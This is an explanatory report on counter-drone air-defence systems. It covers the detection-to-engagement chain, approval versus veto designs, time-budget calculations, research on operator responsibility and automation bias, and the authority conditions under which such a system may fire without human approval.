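# Automatic engagement by counter-drone systems: when the machine may fire without approval, and how operators misread the conditions

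## How a counter-drone system works and where the operator comes in

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and weapons to detect, track, identify and stop small unmanned aircraft. Militaries usually call it a C-UAS, for counter-unmanned aircraft system. Armies use these systems to protect bases and troops in the field. Airports, border agencies and prisons now want them too, because almost anyone can buy a drone that carries a camera for several kilometres. An engagement is the use of a weapon or other countermeasure against one target, from the decision to its effect. In many systems, an engagement begins only when a person approves it. Some systems can also begin one without approval while certain conditions hold, and much then depends on whether the operator knows which arrangement is in force.

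The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a manual of techniques for units facing drones, divides the defence into four steps: detect, identify, decide and engage. Tracking runs alongside them from the first detection. The Army published a newer edition in May 2025 (Soldier Systems Daily, *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*, 2025). In *New Generation of Counter UAS Systems* (2021), a paper on the work of a NATO research group, Dominicus describes much the same process and calls it generic.

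In this example of the steps, a quadcopter, the common four-rotor type of small drone, approaches an air base one afternoon. The scene and numbers are invented, but the types of equipment are real.

### Detection and tracking

A radar will probably register the quadcopter first. It sends out radio pulses and uses the echoes to find the drone's direction, range and altitude, whether or not the drone is in radio contact with a pilot. But a small drone returns a faint echo, often much like a bird's, and flies at about a bird's speed along a similar path. If the radar is set to miss very little, then, as Dominicus points out, it will also produce false contacts, and another sensor has to sort them.

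A radio-frequency receiver picks up the link between drone and pilot. If the signal matches one in its library, the receiver can identify the drone's model, and with several antennas it can also locate the pilot. The receiver works poorly in a city full of radio traffic, and a drone that flies itself may have no link to detect. Microphones can detect drones up to a few hundred metres away. Ordinary and infrared cameras are poor at searching the whole sky, but weather permitting, they are good for examining a drone closely once another sensor has supplied its direction. Military Times also lists receivers for Remote ID, the identifying signal that compliant drones broadcast.

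Detection produces a contact, which shows that something is there and roughly where. In the first generation of radar-and-camera systems, according to Dominicus, a radar operator hands each contact to a second operator, who investigates it with the camera, and often a third person works the countermeasure. That staffing is practical for a summit lasting a few days but not for guarding an air base all year, so the NATO group recommended that software do the handover. By 2026 some systems did this. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) describes interfaces, seen in trials, that turn the camera towards an object when the operator selects it on the map. But Tom Konicki of Honeywell Aerospace told Military Times that operators of some systems must watch six, seven or eight separate screens. His company sells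 software that merges them, which is a reason for some caution about his number, but Doroftei et al. also describe operators dividing their attention among maps, radar scopes, video, radio analysis, alerts and voice channels.

Tracking begins when the system can join a second location report to the first. The U.S. Army distinguishes a location, a static report of where something is at one moment, from a track, which compiles location reports over time. If the radar places the quadcopter at one point and, four seconds later, at a point 56 metres nearer the base, the software treats the two reports as one object and computes a speed of 56 ÷ 4 = 14 metres per second. From then on the system keeps a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity.

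Every later step relies on the track, which is only an estimate. The screen may show it as a symbol, a circle marking the likely error, or a line of bearing with no distance. If the quadcopter passes behind a hangar, the radar loses it, and when an echo reappears the software has to treat it as either the old object or a new one. Even in a highly automated system, one of the operator's tasks is to watch for these breaks and make sure each object keeps its own history.

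### Identification

Identification combines the track with data from the other sensors to judge whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or still unknown. The machine can contribute a lot by running image recognition on the camera feed, matching radio signals against a library and, on the better radars, counting the propellers and their blades. The operator validates the result, checks databases, looks for a payload on the video and calls anyone who might know of a flight in the area.

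Telling birds from drones is perhaps the easiest identification problem, because a good camera picture is usually enough. A picture helps much less in telling whose drone it is. The U.S. Army warns that friendly and enemy forces may fly the same model, and that many friendly drones carry no identification-friend-or-foe equipment, the electronics that identify military aircraft as friendly.

The manual offers two methods, which units generally combine. Positive identification, the preferred one, relies on observed characteristics of the object, such as its appearance or signals. Procedural identification relies on where, when and how the object flies. Planners separate the users of the airspace by area, altitude, heading and time, and an aircraft that keeps to its allotted slot counts as friendly. If the base's own survey drones fly only along the northern fence between two and three o'clock,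 a quadcopter coming in from the south at four looks suspicious, but it may still be a survey drone that is late and off course. Civilian aircraft, such as a light aeroplane or a hobbyist's drone, may also be near the base for ordinary reasons without being part of the military plan.

Sensors also cannot measure intent. Dominicus separates intent from identification, since a drone of known type may be filming, carrying explosives or lost. *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), an Inside Unmanned Systems article on a handbook by the Pentagon's counter-drone Joint Interagency Task Force 401, gives an example of how long the uncertainty can last. In December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. The base moved its F-22 fighters elsewhere before officials could establish what was flying, who was flying it and why.

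The sensors also give conflicting readings. Rain, fog, buildings and radio interference affect each of them differently, and each has its own delay, so an operator may face a radar track that comes and goes, a camera classifier that rates "drone" most likely and a radio receiver that detects nothing. Automatic fusion can reduce these readings to a single label, but Doroftei and colleagues warn that a classifier that gives no reasons can leave the operator with false confidence. Whether units engage a drone labelled "unknown" depends on their orders. Under the order that the U.S. Army calls weapons free, they engage any drone they have not positively identified as friendly; under weapons tight, they engage only those identified as hostile.

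### The decision and the countermeasure

The U.S. Army splits "decide" into two decisions, whether to engage at all and by what means. The first depends on the drone's identity, its course, what lies beneath it and the rules in force. The result may well be an order to leave the drone alone. Shooting down a quadcopter that is hovering with a camera may only prompt the pilot to launch another, and following it home could be more useful. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, the task force's director, told CTC Sentinel (2026) of a recent incursion at a military installation that ended when a team found the ground control station and apprehended the person there.

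Until recently, software played a small part in these decisions. Dominicus found in 2021 that most systems gave the operator a map and perhaps a warning sound. His group wanted a ranked list of threats and advice on which countermeasure to use against each. The newer Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount that the US Marine Corps has selected for its mobile air-defence vehicles, goes much further. It can detect, identify, track and acquire a target by itself, then present it to an operator, who approves the firing. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* argues that the final button press means little when software has already chosen, tracked and recommended the target. This is an argument about the design, with no evidence of how Bullfrog's operators behave, but it does show that the operator now comes in late and depends on what the machine has put on the screen.

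The choice of countermeasure matters because the consequences of a mistake differ so much:

- **Jamming** blocks the radio link or the satellite navigation signal. Depending on its settings, a jammed drone may land, hover or fly back to its starting point. Jamming across a wide band disturbs other radio users, and satellite jamming affects every receiver nearby.
- **Guns** destroy or damage the drone, and the bullets and wreckage come down somewhere. The Bullfrog's machine gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute and has an effective range of 800 metres. Since people aiming by hand rarely hit a small drone, the aiming too has moved to the machine.
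- **Interceptor drones** fly to the target and disable it, some by collision. Ross describes the Bumblebee, a small interceptor whose software recognises the target and carries out the final attack.
- **Lasers** heat a vulnerable part of the drone or blind its camera. They can reach several kilometres in good weather and cost little per shot.

High-power microwave weapons damage a drone's electronics. Their beam spreads, so they can disable several drones in one engagement but cannot single out one drone at a distance. Jamming also carries some risk, since a drone without its signals may crash onto whatever is below. Still, an operator who jams a friendly quadcopter by mistake will often get it back, unlike one who shoots it. Dominicus accordingly suggests that fully automatic decisions might be acceptable where the countermeasure carries little risk, or where the threat is high. These two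 conditions can conflict, because a high threat also leads people to use guns, which carry more risk.

After the shot the sensors keep following the target in case it survives, and the sequence can begin again.

### Who has the last word

Everything up to the decision can run automatically without settling who makes it. There are three basic arrangements. Under *approval required*, the system engages only after an operator says yes. Under *supervised autonomy*, the system engages by itself unless an operator stops it. With no supervision, the system engages and nobody is in a position to intervene. Suppose the system has classed the quadcopter as hostile and the authority conditions, the tests that must all be met before it may engage without approval, are satisfied:

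| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | No engagement | Can start it |
| Supervised autonomy | Engagement | Can stop it, if the command comes in time |
| No supervision | Engagement | Nothing, once the system is running |

The middle column matters most. If the operator does nothing, the system will not fire in the first row but may fire in the second, even though the map, the track and the drone may look the same in both.

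Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, write that operator approval suits decisions with long intervals between them, such as planning a route. Supervision suits situations where a person may be too slow and need not approve every action, and a system may have to run unsupervised where regular communication with an operator is impossible. Drone defence is often a case for supervision, since operators may have only a few tens of seconds in total.

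The degree of human control need not be fixed for a given machine. Dominicus writes that interceptor drones can range from tight human control to full autonomy. The Bullfrog's maker, replying to criticism, said that the weapon has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous engagement. If so, the approval requirement depends on software, and a different setting or version could in principle remove it. A setting that changes how a system responds to the same situation is called a mode. Updates can also change a system's behaviour. Ross considers it an advantage of the Bumblebee that new software will make an interceptor bought today more capable in a year, but an operator trained on last year's version may have an outdated understanding of the system.

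The US task force's handbook, as summarised by Inside Unmanned Systems, describes artificial intelligence as a way to sort sensor data and states that it "does not counter drones. People do." But the handbook also expects autonomy to have wider latitude in combat than in defence of the homeland, and the NATO group recommended moving from human approval towards human supervision.

### The trouble with "the loop"

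Most writing on the subject uses other terms for these arrangements. Hobbs and Li define a human as "in the loop" when approval is required, "on the loop" under supervised autonomy, and "out of the loop" when there is no supervision. The terms do no harm when used this strictly.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that the term "human in the loop" is seldom used so strictly and has come to suggest safety without any account of what the human does. They trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "loop". A control loop runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, and a person inside it gives instructions. In an information loop, as in "keep me in the loop", a person hears what is going on and normally need not act. Someone who watches a screen while a weapon fires is in an information loop, but a brochure can make it sound as if they are in the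 control loop.

Wilson and colleagues also argue that decision systems contain no real loop, because the outcome does not return to where the information came from. That argument fits counter-drone systems badly, because the outcome does return to the sensors, which check for a miss. Their complaint about vagueness still applies in full, and their better question is whether the machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction. This report prefers the terms "approval required" and "supervised autonomy" because they make the answer explicit.

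Even the plainer terms describe only what the system will do, and with any system that can fire by itself, it also matters whether the operator knows when it may do so. Suppose the quadcopter is a survey drone off its route that the software has classed as hostile. An operator who believes that approval is required will take a moment to phone the survey team, and under supervised autonomy the system may fire during the call. If the drone really is hostile and the system does require approval, an operator who believes the opposite will wait for it to fire instead of approving the shot.

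## Approval, veto and the seconds available

If an operator spends a minute phoning the survey team while a quadcopter approaches at 14 metres per second, the drone comes 840 metres nearer before the operator has an answer. An approval requirement is practical only if the drone is still far enough away when the operator has decided, and a short calculation can show whether it will be.

### The time budget

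The calculation begins with two distances from the base. One is the range at which the sensors first detect the drone. The other is the last safe intercept range, the closest point at which the defenders can still stop the drone without its wreckage or explosives reaching the base. Dividing the stretch between the two by the drone's speed gives the total time available. Identification uses some of that time, and the interceptor needs some to fly out. The operator gets the rest:

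decision time = (detection range − last safe intercept range) ÷ speed − identification time − interceptor flight time

In an example with invented figures, an attack drone flies straight towards the base at 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres an hour. The radar detects it at 2,000 metres, and the defenders have to stop it by 300 metres, which gives them 42.5 seconds. If the system takes 10 seconds to identify the drone and an interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach it, 17.5 seconds remain for the decision. In that time the drone flies from 1,600 metres out to 900 metres, and an interceptor launched any later will arrive too late.

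This is enough time for a single drone. An operator who needs five seconds to read the label, glance at the video and press the button could approve three engagements with 2.5 seconds left over. If six drones arrived together, approving all six engagements would take 30 seconds. The operator could approve only three, and the other three drones would reach the base even if every decision were right and every interceptor hit.

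The example is also generous to the defenders. It assumes that the software identifies all six drones at once, that an interceptor stands ready for each, and that the operator moves from one decision to the next without a pause. Changing one value at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Total time | Decision time | Engagements one operator can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 s | 17.5 s | 3 |
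| Drone flies at 14 m/s | 121.4 s | 96.4 s | 19 |
| Drone flies at 60 m/s | 28.3 s | 3.3 s | 0 |
| Radar detects it at 1,500 m | 30 s | 5 s | 1 |
| Radar detects it at 2,500 m | 55 s | 30 s | 6 |
| Identification takes 5 s | 42.5 s | 22.5 s | 4 |

Identification and the interceptor's flight take 25 seconds whatever the drone's speed, so a faster drone cuts the operator's decision time by a much larger proportion than the total time. At 68 metres per second, the operator has no time left to decide. In the six-drone case, another 500 metres of radar range would let one operator deal with all the drones. Adding a second operator would also be enough, if the two divided the drones without overlap. These remedies have limits, because at the speed in that case each further drone needs another 200 metres of warning, and small drones are hard to detect far away.

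Weapons run out of time as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) simulated 50 drones attacking four weapons that had to turn towards each target, track it, fire and recharge. The defenders could not stop every drone, so the order in which they engaged them mattered. Palmas trained software by trial and error to choose a target for each weapon, and over hundreds of simulated attacks it let through less damage on average than a hand-written rule. The simulation leaves out the time a person would need to approve each choice. It does suggest that, in the six-drone case, an operator with only three approvals to give should use them on the most dangerous drones, and that removing the operator helps only until the weapons cannot engage targets any faster.

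### Four ways of giving permission

Designers can involve an operator during those 17.5 seconds in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens to a drone the operator has not reviewed.

In the simplest design, the operator *approves each target*. In a second design, the software groups tracks that look alike and move together, and the operator can *approve a group* with one decision. Even a careful decision of 15 seconds then fits in the time available.

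The *veto* design is supervised autonomy with a time limit. The system indicates which target it is about to engage, and the operator has a limited time, called the veto window, to stop it.

With *permission in advance*, a commander authorises the system to engage anything that meets the authority conditions within a set area and period, and nobody reviews individual targets. The operator may still be able to switch the whole system off. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships against fast-moving threats, can fire without approval for each shot, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025).

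| Design | Operator is silent | Operator is overloaded by six drones | Link to the operator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each target | No engagement | System engages three, three get through | No engagement |
| Approve a group | No engagement | System engages all six after one decision | No engagement |
| Veto | System engages when the window closes | System engages all six, three without review | System engages and nobody can stop it, unless loss of the link is an inhibit |
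| Permission in advance | System engages while the conditions hold | System engages all six without review | System engages until the permission runs out or the conditions fail |

In the overloaded case, suppose that one of the six drones is the base's own survey drone, which the software has labelled hostile. The operator has time to review three drones, picks them at random, and always recognises the survey drone when reviewing it. Every interceptor hits. If the operator has to approve each target, the survey drone is always safe, but on average 2.5 of the five attack drones get through. Under the veto design, no attack drone gets through, but the system shoots down the survey drone half the time. The operator does the same work in both cases, and the designs differ only in whether the system fires on the three unreviewed drones.

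Group approval and permission in advance also stop all the attackers, but they bring down the survey drone every time unless the operator notices it in the group or one of the conditions excludes it. In group approval, the operator approves a cluster on a map, and the more drones in the cluster, the less the operator is likely to know about any one of them. Having a person approve may therefore make group approval look safer than it is compared with permission in advance.

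The length of the veto window is a design choice too. If the system waits until the last safe moment to launch, the operator has the full 17.5 seconds to veto, but there is no time for a second interceptor if the first one misses. Launching as soon as identification ends leaves time for a second interceptor but no time to veto before launch. If the interceptor is a drone that accepts a recall command in flight, the operator could veto until just before impact, 32.5 seconds after identification, which is enough time for six five-second decisions. With a gun, the operator can veto only until the first shot, because bullets cannot be recalled.

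Under a veto design, the system fires whether the operator agrees, has fainted, has left the room or has lost the data link. It can distinguish agreement from absence only if it checks that someone is there, for example by requiring a regular signal from the console and withholding fire when the signal stops. This protects friendly aircraft from an unattended weapon, but it also means that a broken cable stops the system from defending the base.

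### What the operator adds

Requiring approval is worth the seconds it takes only if the operator sometimes has good reason to decide differently from the machine. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of how much the person contributes to causing the outcome. They call it comparative causal responsibility and express it as a number from 0 to 1. It does not determine who is legally or morally to blame, though they hope it will inform that question.

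The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For an event with several possible outcomes, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event with a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For a system that labels an object and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

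Z is the outcome, engagement or no engagement, and Y is the machine's label. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome for someone who knows nothing about the object. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. This remaining uncertainty comes from the operator, because the model has no other source of variation. In the general version, Y covers everything the automation has measured, inferred and selected.

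A simple case with invented values shows how the formula works. The machine labels half of all objects hostile. The operator follows the label nine times out of ten, whichever label it is, so the system ends up engaging half of all objects and H(Z) is one bit. For someone who knows the label, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. H(Z|Y) is then −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, and the operator's responsibility is 0.47 ÷ 1 = 0.47. Other operators score as follows:

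| How often the operator departs from the label | H(Z\|Y) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| One time in 50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One time in 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Half the time | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the formula gives full responsibility to an operator who departs from the label half the time, though that person might as well be tossing a coin. The scale measures only the operator's influence, so a high score does not mean that the influence did any good.

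Douer and Meyer therefore assume a rational operator when they apply the model to a weapon that detects and classifies targets automatically. The operator knows how good the machine is and weighs its label against their own observation. The operator and the machine each have a detection sensitivity, which is the gap, in standard deviations, between the average reading for a real target and the average reading for a harmless object. In the main numerical example, one object in five is a real target.

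The operator's responsibility depends mostly on the ratio between the machine's sensitivity and the operator's. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. When the operator is more than three times as sensitive as the machine, the operator is almost fully responsible. Responsibility is 40–60% if both are equally good and 60–80% if both are equally poor, because a weak machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind. Responsibility can also rise when the operator and the designers disagree about how bad a mistaken engagement would be. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, responsibility rose from under 10% to 40–50% once the thresholds at which the two would engage differed by a factor of more than ten.

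Approval and veto can lead to the same outcome in this model. In both designs the operator sees the label, adds their own information and makes the final decision. The only difference is whether the operator must act to allow the system to fire or to stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop is "not always as substantial as commonly perceived", but they state that this result depends on the model ignoring time. In the six-drone example the operator runs out of time, so the choice between approval and veto determines what happens to half of the drones.

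The model also makes the favourable assumption that the operator's and the machine's observations are independent, as they would be if one used a camera and the other a radio receiver. An operator who sees only the fused label has no independent observation, so their responsibility would be lower. The most useful thing an operator can add is probably information that the sensors lack, such as the fact that a survey flight is running late. But finding that out requires a phone call, which takes much longer than 17.5 seconds. A tight time limit therefore leaves the operator enough time to press a button but not to get this information.

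*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a common fault in a dairy factory and compared the calculated responsibility with the judgements of people in different jobs there. The automation was so much better than the operator at recognising the fault that following it was always the best course, so the operator's calculated responsibility was zero. Douer and Meyer warn that if something went wrong, a company might still blame an operator who had rightly trusted the automation. A dairy fault is a far more regular event than an unknown aircraft, so this result is weak evidence about drone defence, but drone operators could also be held responsible for outcomes they barely influence.

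Some evidence indicates that the model describes what people do. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's calculated values with the share people contributed in an experiment and with how responsible they felt. The paper that introduces the model reports that a first empirical analysis supported using it to predict how much responsibility users take on.

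### Approval and veto in experiments

Experiments that compare approval with veto mostly involve people supervising several friendly drones, which is slower work than air defence. Researchers usually call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". These terms match levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts.

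In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each control four simulated drones on strike missions, with three people at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons when preset rules allowed it, and a box on the screen gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Occasionally a chat message removed a target from the list, and the operator had to make sure no drone attacked it.

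Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions, a statistically significant difference. People using the veto system and people doing everything by hand made more of these errors than people at the two levels of automation in between. That difference was not significant, but with three people at each level, only a very large effect would have been detectable. Cummings and Mitchell nonetheless see a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking. The veto group had the best understanding of the current situation when questioned (a marginally significant difference), but they did not reliably check the computer's next shot against the latest list.

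*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the longer report on the experiment, gives a stronger impression. It says the veto level performed best on several measures but had more cases of a drone destroying a friendly target. Both findings are plausible, and both come from the same three researchers.

The experiment is also a weak test of approval. At the automation level closest to approval, the software predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but participants still armed and fired by hand. This group did worst in the busy sessions, apparently because its particular display drew attention to future bottlenecks, and people kept asking for delays while current tasks piled up. Cummings and Mitchell also describe two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues, in which operators controlled up to four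 vehicles. Approval beat both manual control and veto in the first study, but there was no difference in the second.

In the busy sessions, an overloaded participant who dealt with only two vehicles at a time missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four at once, left one circling for almost five minutes without noticing, missed six targets and sent a vehicle through a danger area. If air defence is similar, an operator who spreads 17.5 seconds over six drones may do worse than one who gives up on three of them from the start. The earlier arithmetic assumed that the operator would make this choice immediately and without second thoughts.

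Automation bias has been easier to measure where the correct answer is known. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, making 560 assessments with advice from an AI system. In 67 of them, the advice led a pathologist to move their estimate across the 25% threshold. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, so bad advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of all assessments. The rate among assessments with bad advice must be higher, since the 560 include many where the advice was good. Time pressure left the 7% unchanged but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small for formal tests, so this is only descriptive.

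Time pressure does not always make people rely more on automation. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) describes a driving-simulator experiment in which participants chose whether to follow an automated car's suggestion, in some trials within half a second. With less time, they followed it more often when the task was to avoid a collision, but became more conservative when overtaking or choosing a route. A drone heading for a base resembles the collision task more than the others, so operators short of time might be more likely to follow the system's recommendation. But responding to a suggestion in a driving simulator is very different from deciding to fire, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

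Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, recommend approval over veto because having to consent keeps the operator active, but make an exception when almost no time remains. They also want the interface to lay out the steps of a decision and prompt the operator to question them. This is sensible for slower decisions but hard to fit into five seconds. Their preference for approval is a design judgement by human factors specialists, and the experiments described here neither confirm nor refute it.

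### The dispute over delegating

At a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, in August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the U.S. Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued for delegating more to machines. He wanted systems that could tell threats apart, positively identify them and choose the right interceptor or other countermeasure by themselves. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. In Defense One's account, future defences would have to be accurate and trustworthy enough to stop large numbers of drones and missiles without human involvement. His reason was that drone swarms were growing, and he expected them soon to overwhelm current defences.

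The headline's "act first, ask later" is stronger than anything the article quotes Gainey as saying. He was describing a goal and made accuracy a condition of it. He also thought that committing more sensors, intelligence and people to the task was more important than relying on autonomy alone.

The time budget supports both parts of his statement. Against six drones, either better sensors or a second operator can leave enough time to approve each shot. Against 20, a single operator would need 100 seconds of decision time, and so a detection range of 5,300 metres. Above some size of attack, requiring approval for every shot means accepting that some drones will get through. Supporters of delegation can also cite Phalanx as evidence that navies have long accepted automatic fire. Defense One notes a weakness in that precedent, which is that a ship in open water has few bystanders around it.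 There are many around an air base next to a town, and friendly drones may be in the air as well.

It is unclear whether the technology meets Gainey's condition. Operators and Army officials said that new autonomous software for the Bumblebee interceptor was making progress but needed more development before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026).

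The case against delegation begins with existing systems. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems with automated or autonomous features and studied four systems that had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft, including the Patriot missile system. They argue that human control over such systems has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems are too fast and complex and demand too much of them. Control has also come to mean less over the years, as each new automated function has taken a little more away from the operator. Operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, a role that Bode and Watts call minimal but impossibly complex.

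Bode and Watts list three things that an operator needs for real control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, have an adequate grasp of the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choices instead of trusting them too much. The operator should also be able to abort an attack. These requirements are much stricter than having an approve button, and a system could meet the ordinary definition of "in the loop" while failing all three. Bode and Watts want international law to make them binding. They say that rigorous training is necessary but will not solve the problem by itself.

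All four of the systems they studied closely had been involved in disasters, so the cases show how supervision can fail but not how often. Engagements that an operator rightly stopped or allowed seldom lead to an investigation. The argument about time does not depend on those cases, though, and the example of the six drones supports it independently. An operator who has five seconds for each drone can read a label but has little time to question it.

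Supporters of automation can accept much of this and draw the opposite conclusion. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve the system's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation added that automation can itself be a way to put human judgement into effect. On this view, people exercise control when they design and test the weapon and decide where to use it, and a hurried approval adds nothing. Douer and Meyer's results support the point about reflexive approval, because an operator who always follows a better machine has no measurable influence. But they also give a reason to keep the operator wherever that person has independent information and enough time to use it.

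Bode and Watts reply that control at the moment of use is decisive and that control at earlier stages cannot replace it. In the survey drone example, engineers can test at length whether the software distinguishes a quadcopter from a bird, but they cannot know during design that a survey flight will run 50 minutes late on a particular afternoon. Someone at the base may know, but that can protect the drone only if they reach the operator before the veto window closes, or if someone has already entered the new flight time into the conditions under which the system may fire.

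## The conditions under which the system may fire by itself

The system may fire at a track without approval only while the track passes every test on a list called the authority conditions. One of these tests is for friendly flights, and entering a new flight time protects the survey drone only if the system runs that test before it fires. Together, the conditions set the authority boundary, which separates situations in which the system must ask for approval from those in which it may act by itself.

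DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has demonstrated such a system at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Gregory Avicola, who managed the programme, told Defense Daily that the software combines the sensor data, sorts living things from man-made ones and assesses whether a contact is behaving threateningly. Users can program the rules of engagement it applies in that assessment, so two copies of the system may respond differently to the same drone. After the assessment, the system assigns an interceptor, and the operator can stop it from engaging.

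### One rule made of seven tests

For an invented system that defends an air base, the rule might be:

may fire without approval = mode AND zone AND class AND motion AND time AND weapon AND NOT inhibit

| Test | Passes when | Guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Someone has switched the system to automatic | Automatic fire when commanders want a person to approve each shot |
| Zone | The track is inside the defended zone | Shots at aircraft that are no concern of the base |
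| Class | The software labels the object a hostile drone with a confidence of at least 0.90 | Shots at birds, light aeroplanes and friendly drones |
| Motion | The object is flying towards the site at a speed typical of attack drones | Shots at drones that are hovering or leaving |
| Time | Less than 6 seconds remain for a decision | Automatic fire while a person still has time to decide |
| Weapon | An interceptor is ready and can arrive before the drone reaches the last safe intercept range | Launches that cannot succeed |
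| Inhibit | Blocks fire if, for example, a friendly aircraft is in the sector | Harm to friendly aircraft and bystanders |

The system may fire by itself only if a track passes all seven tests. If the track fails on mode, zone, class, motion or time, the system requests approval and the operator can still order the shot. If no weapon can reach the drone, or an inhibit applies, nobody can fire and pressing the approve button does nothing. When the system holds fire, the operator needs to know which test failed, because that determines whether they can still order the shot.

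Adding tests makes mistaken shots rarer, but it also makes the system fail to fire more often when it should. Suppose each of the seven tests gives the right answer for a real attacker 98% of the time and their errors are independent. All seven will be right about 87% of the time (0.98⁷). In the other 13% or so, the system will ask for approval or do nothing, though the operator may expect it to fire. An eighth test of the same quality would raise that 13% to about 15%.

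### How the tests fail

The assumption of independent errors is optimistic because the software calculates zone, motion and time from the same track. If the radar confuses two drones as their paths cross, all three results can be wrong together. Even a correct track can mislead, because the base's own drones fly towards the base when they return. A returning survey drone may pass the zone and motion tests as easily as an attacker.

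The mode test checks only the system's setting, not the drone, so it fails when the setting stays in place after the reason for it has gone. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the US Army sent its Patriot air and missile defence batteries into Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, which would have required fast, largely automatic responses. In the first 30 days, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties.

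Those two figures also show how the class test can fail. If a piece of software recognised every real missile and mislabelled only one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 9 correct labels and 41 false ones over those 30 days, so 82% of its "missiles" would have been aircraft. This calculation unrealistically assumes that every sortie passed in front of a battery, but a rare threat in busy airspace increases the share of false labels from any classifier. A confidence score of 0.90 is reliable only if the traffic resembles the traffic on which engineers checked the scores.

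Under the time test, the system asks for approval only when the operator has time to think, and otherwise decides by itself. A drone that the radar detects late may therefore never reach the approval stage. For example, a drone detected at 1,500 metres and approaching at 40 metres per second is 1,100 metres away after the software has taken 10 seconds to classify it. Five seconds then remain, so the system may fire at once. Late detection could have an ordinary cause, such as rain or a hill, and it leaves the system with only a short track to use in the other tests.

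A system may pass the weapon test only briefly. The US Navy's Phalanx gun carries 1,550 rounds, and according to the Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft and 3,000 against other threats, including small boats. That is enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire at the higher rate and 31 at the lower. A system with an empty magazine holds fire just as it would if it had found a friendly aircraft, so an operator who has watched it stop five drones may wait for it to stop the sixth.

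An inhibit covers only aircraft that a sensor has detected or a person has entered. The late survey flight had no inhibit. The opposite error occurs if nobody removes the entry after the survey drone lands, because the system will then leave that sector undefended for no current reason.

### Three drones

The invented example uses three attack drones of the same model, all flying straight at the site at 40 metres per second. The software has labelled each one hostile with a confidence of 0.95. The system is in automatic mode, all three drones are inside the defended zone, and an interceptor is ready for each. The defenders must stop a drone by 300 metres, and an interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach its target at any range. Identification is complete, so the time budget reduces to:

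time left = (range − 300) ÷ 40 − 15

| Drone | Range | Friendly aircraft in its sector | Time left | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 m | No | 17.5 − 15 = 2.5 s | Fires without approval |
| B | 1,500 m | No | 30 − 15 = 15 s | Requests approval |
| C | 1,000 m | Yes | 17.5 − 15 = 2.5 s | Does not fire, even with approval |

On a map that shows only type, speed and label, the three drones differ only in position, and A and C are equally far away. The table is also correct for only a moment. Drone A's interceptor will meet it 15 seconds later at 400 metres, 100 metres short of the limit.

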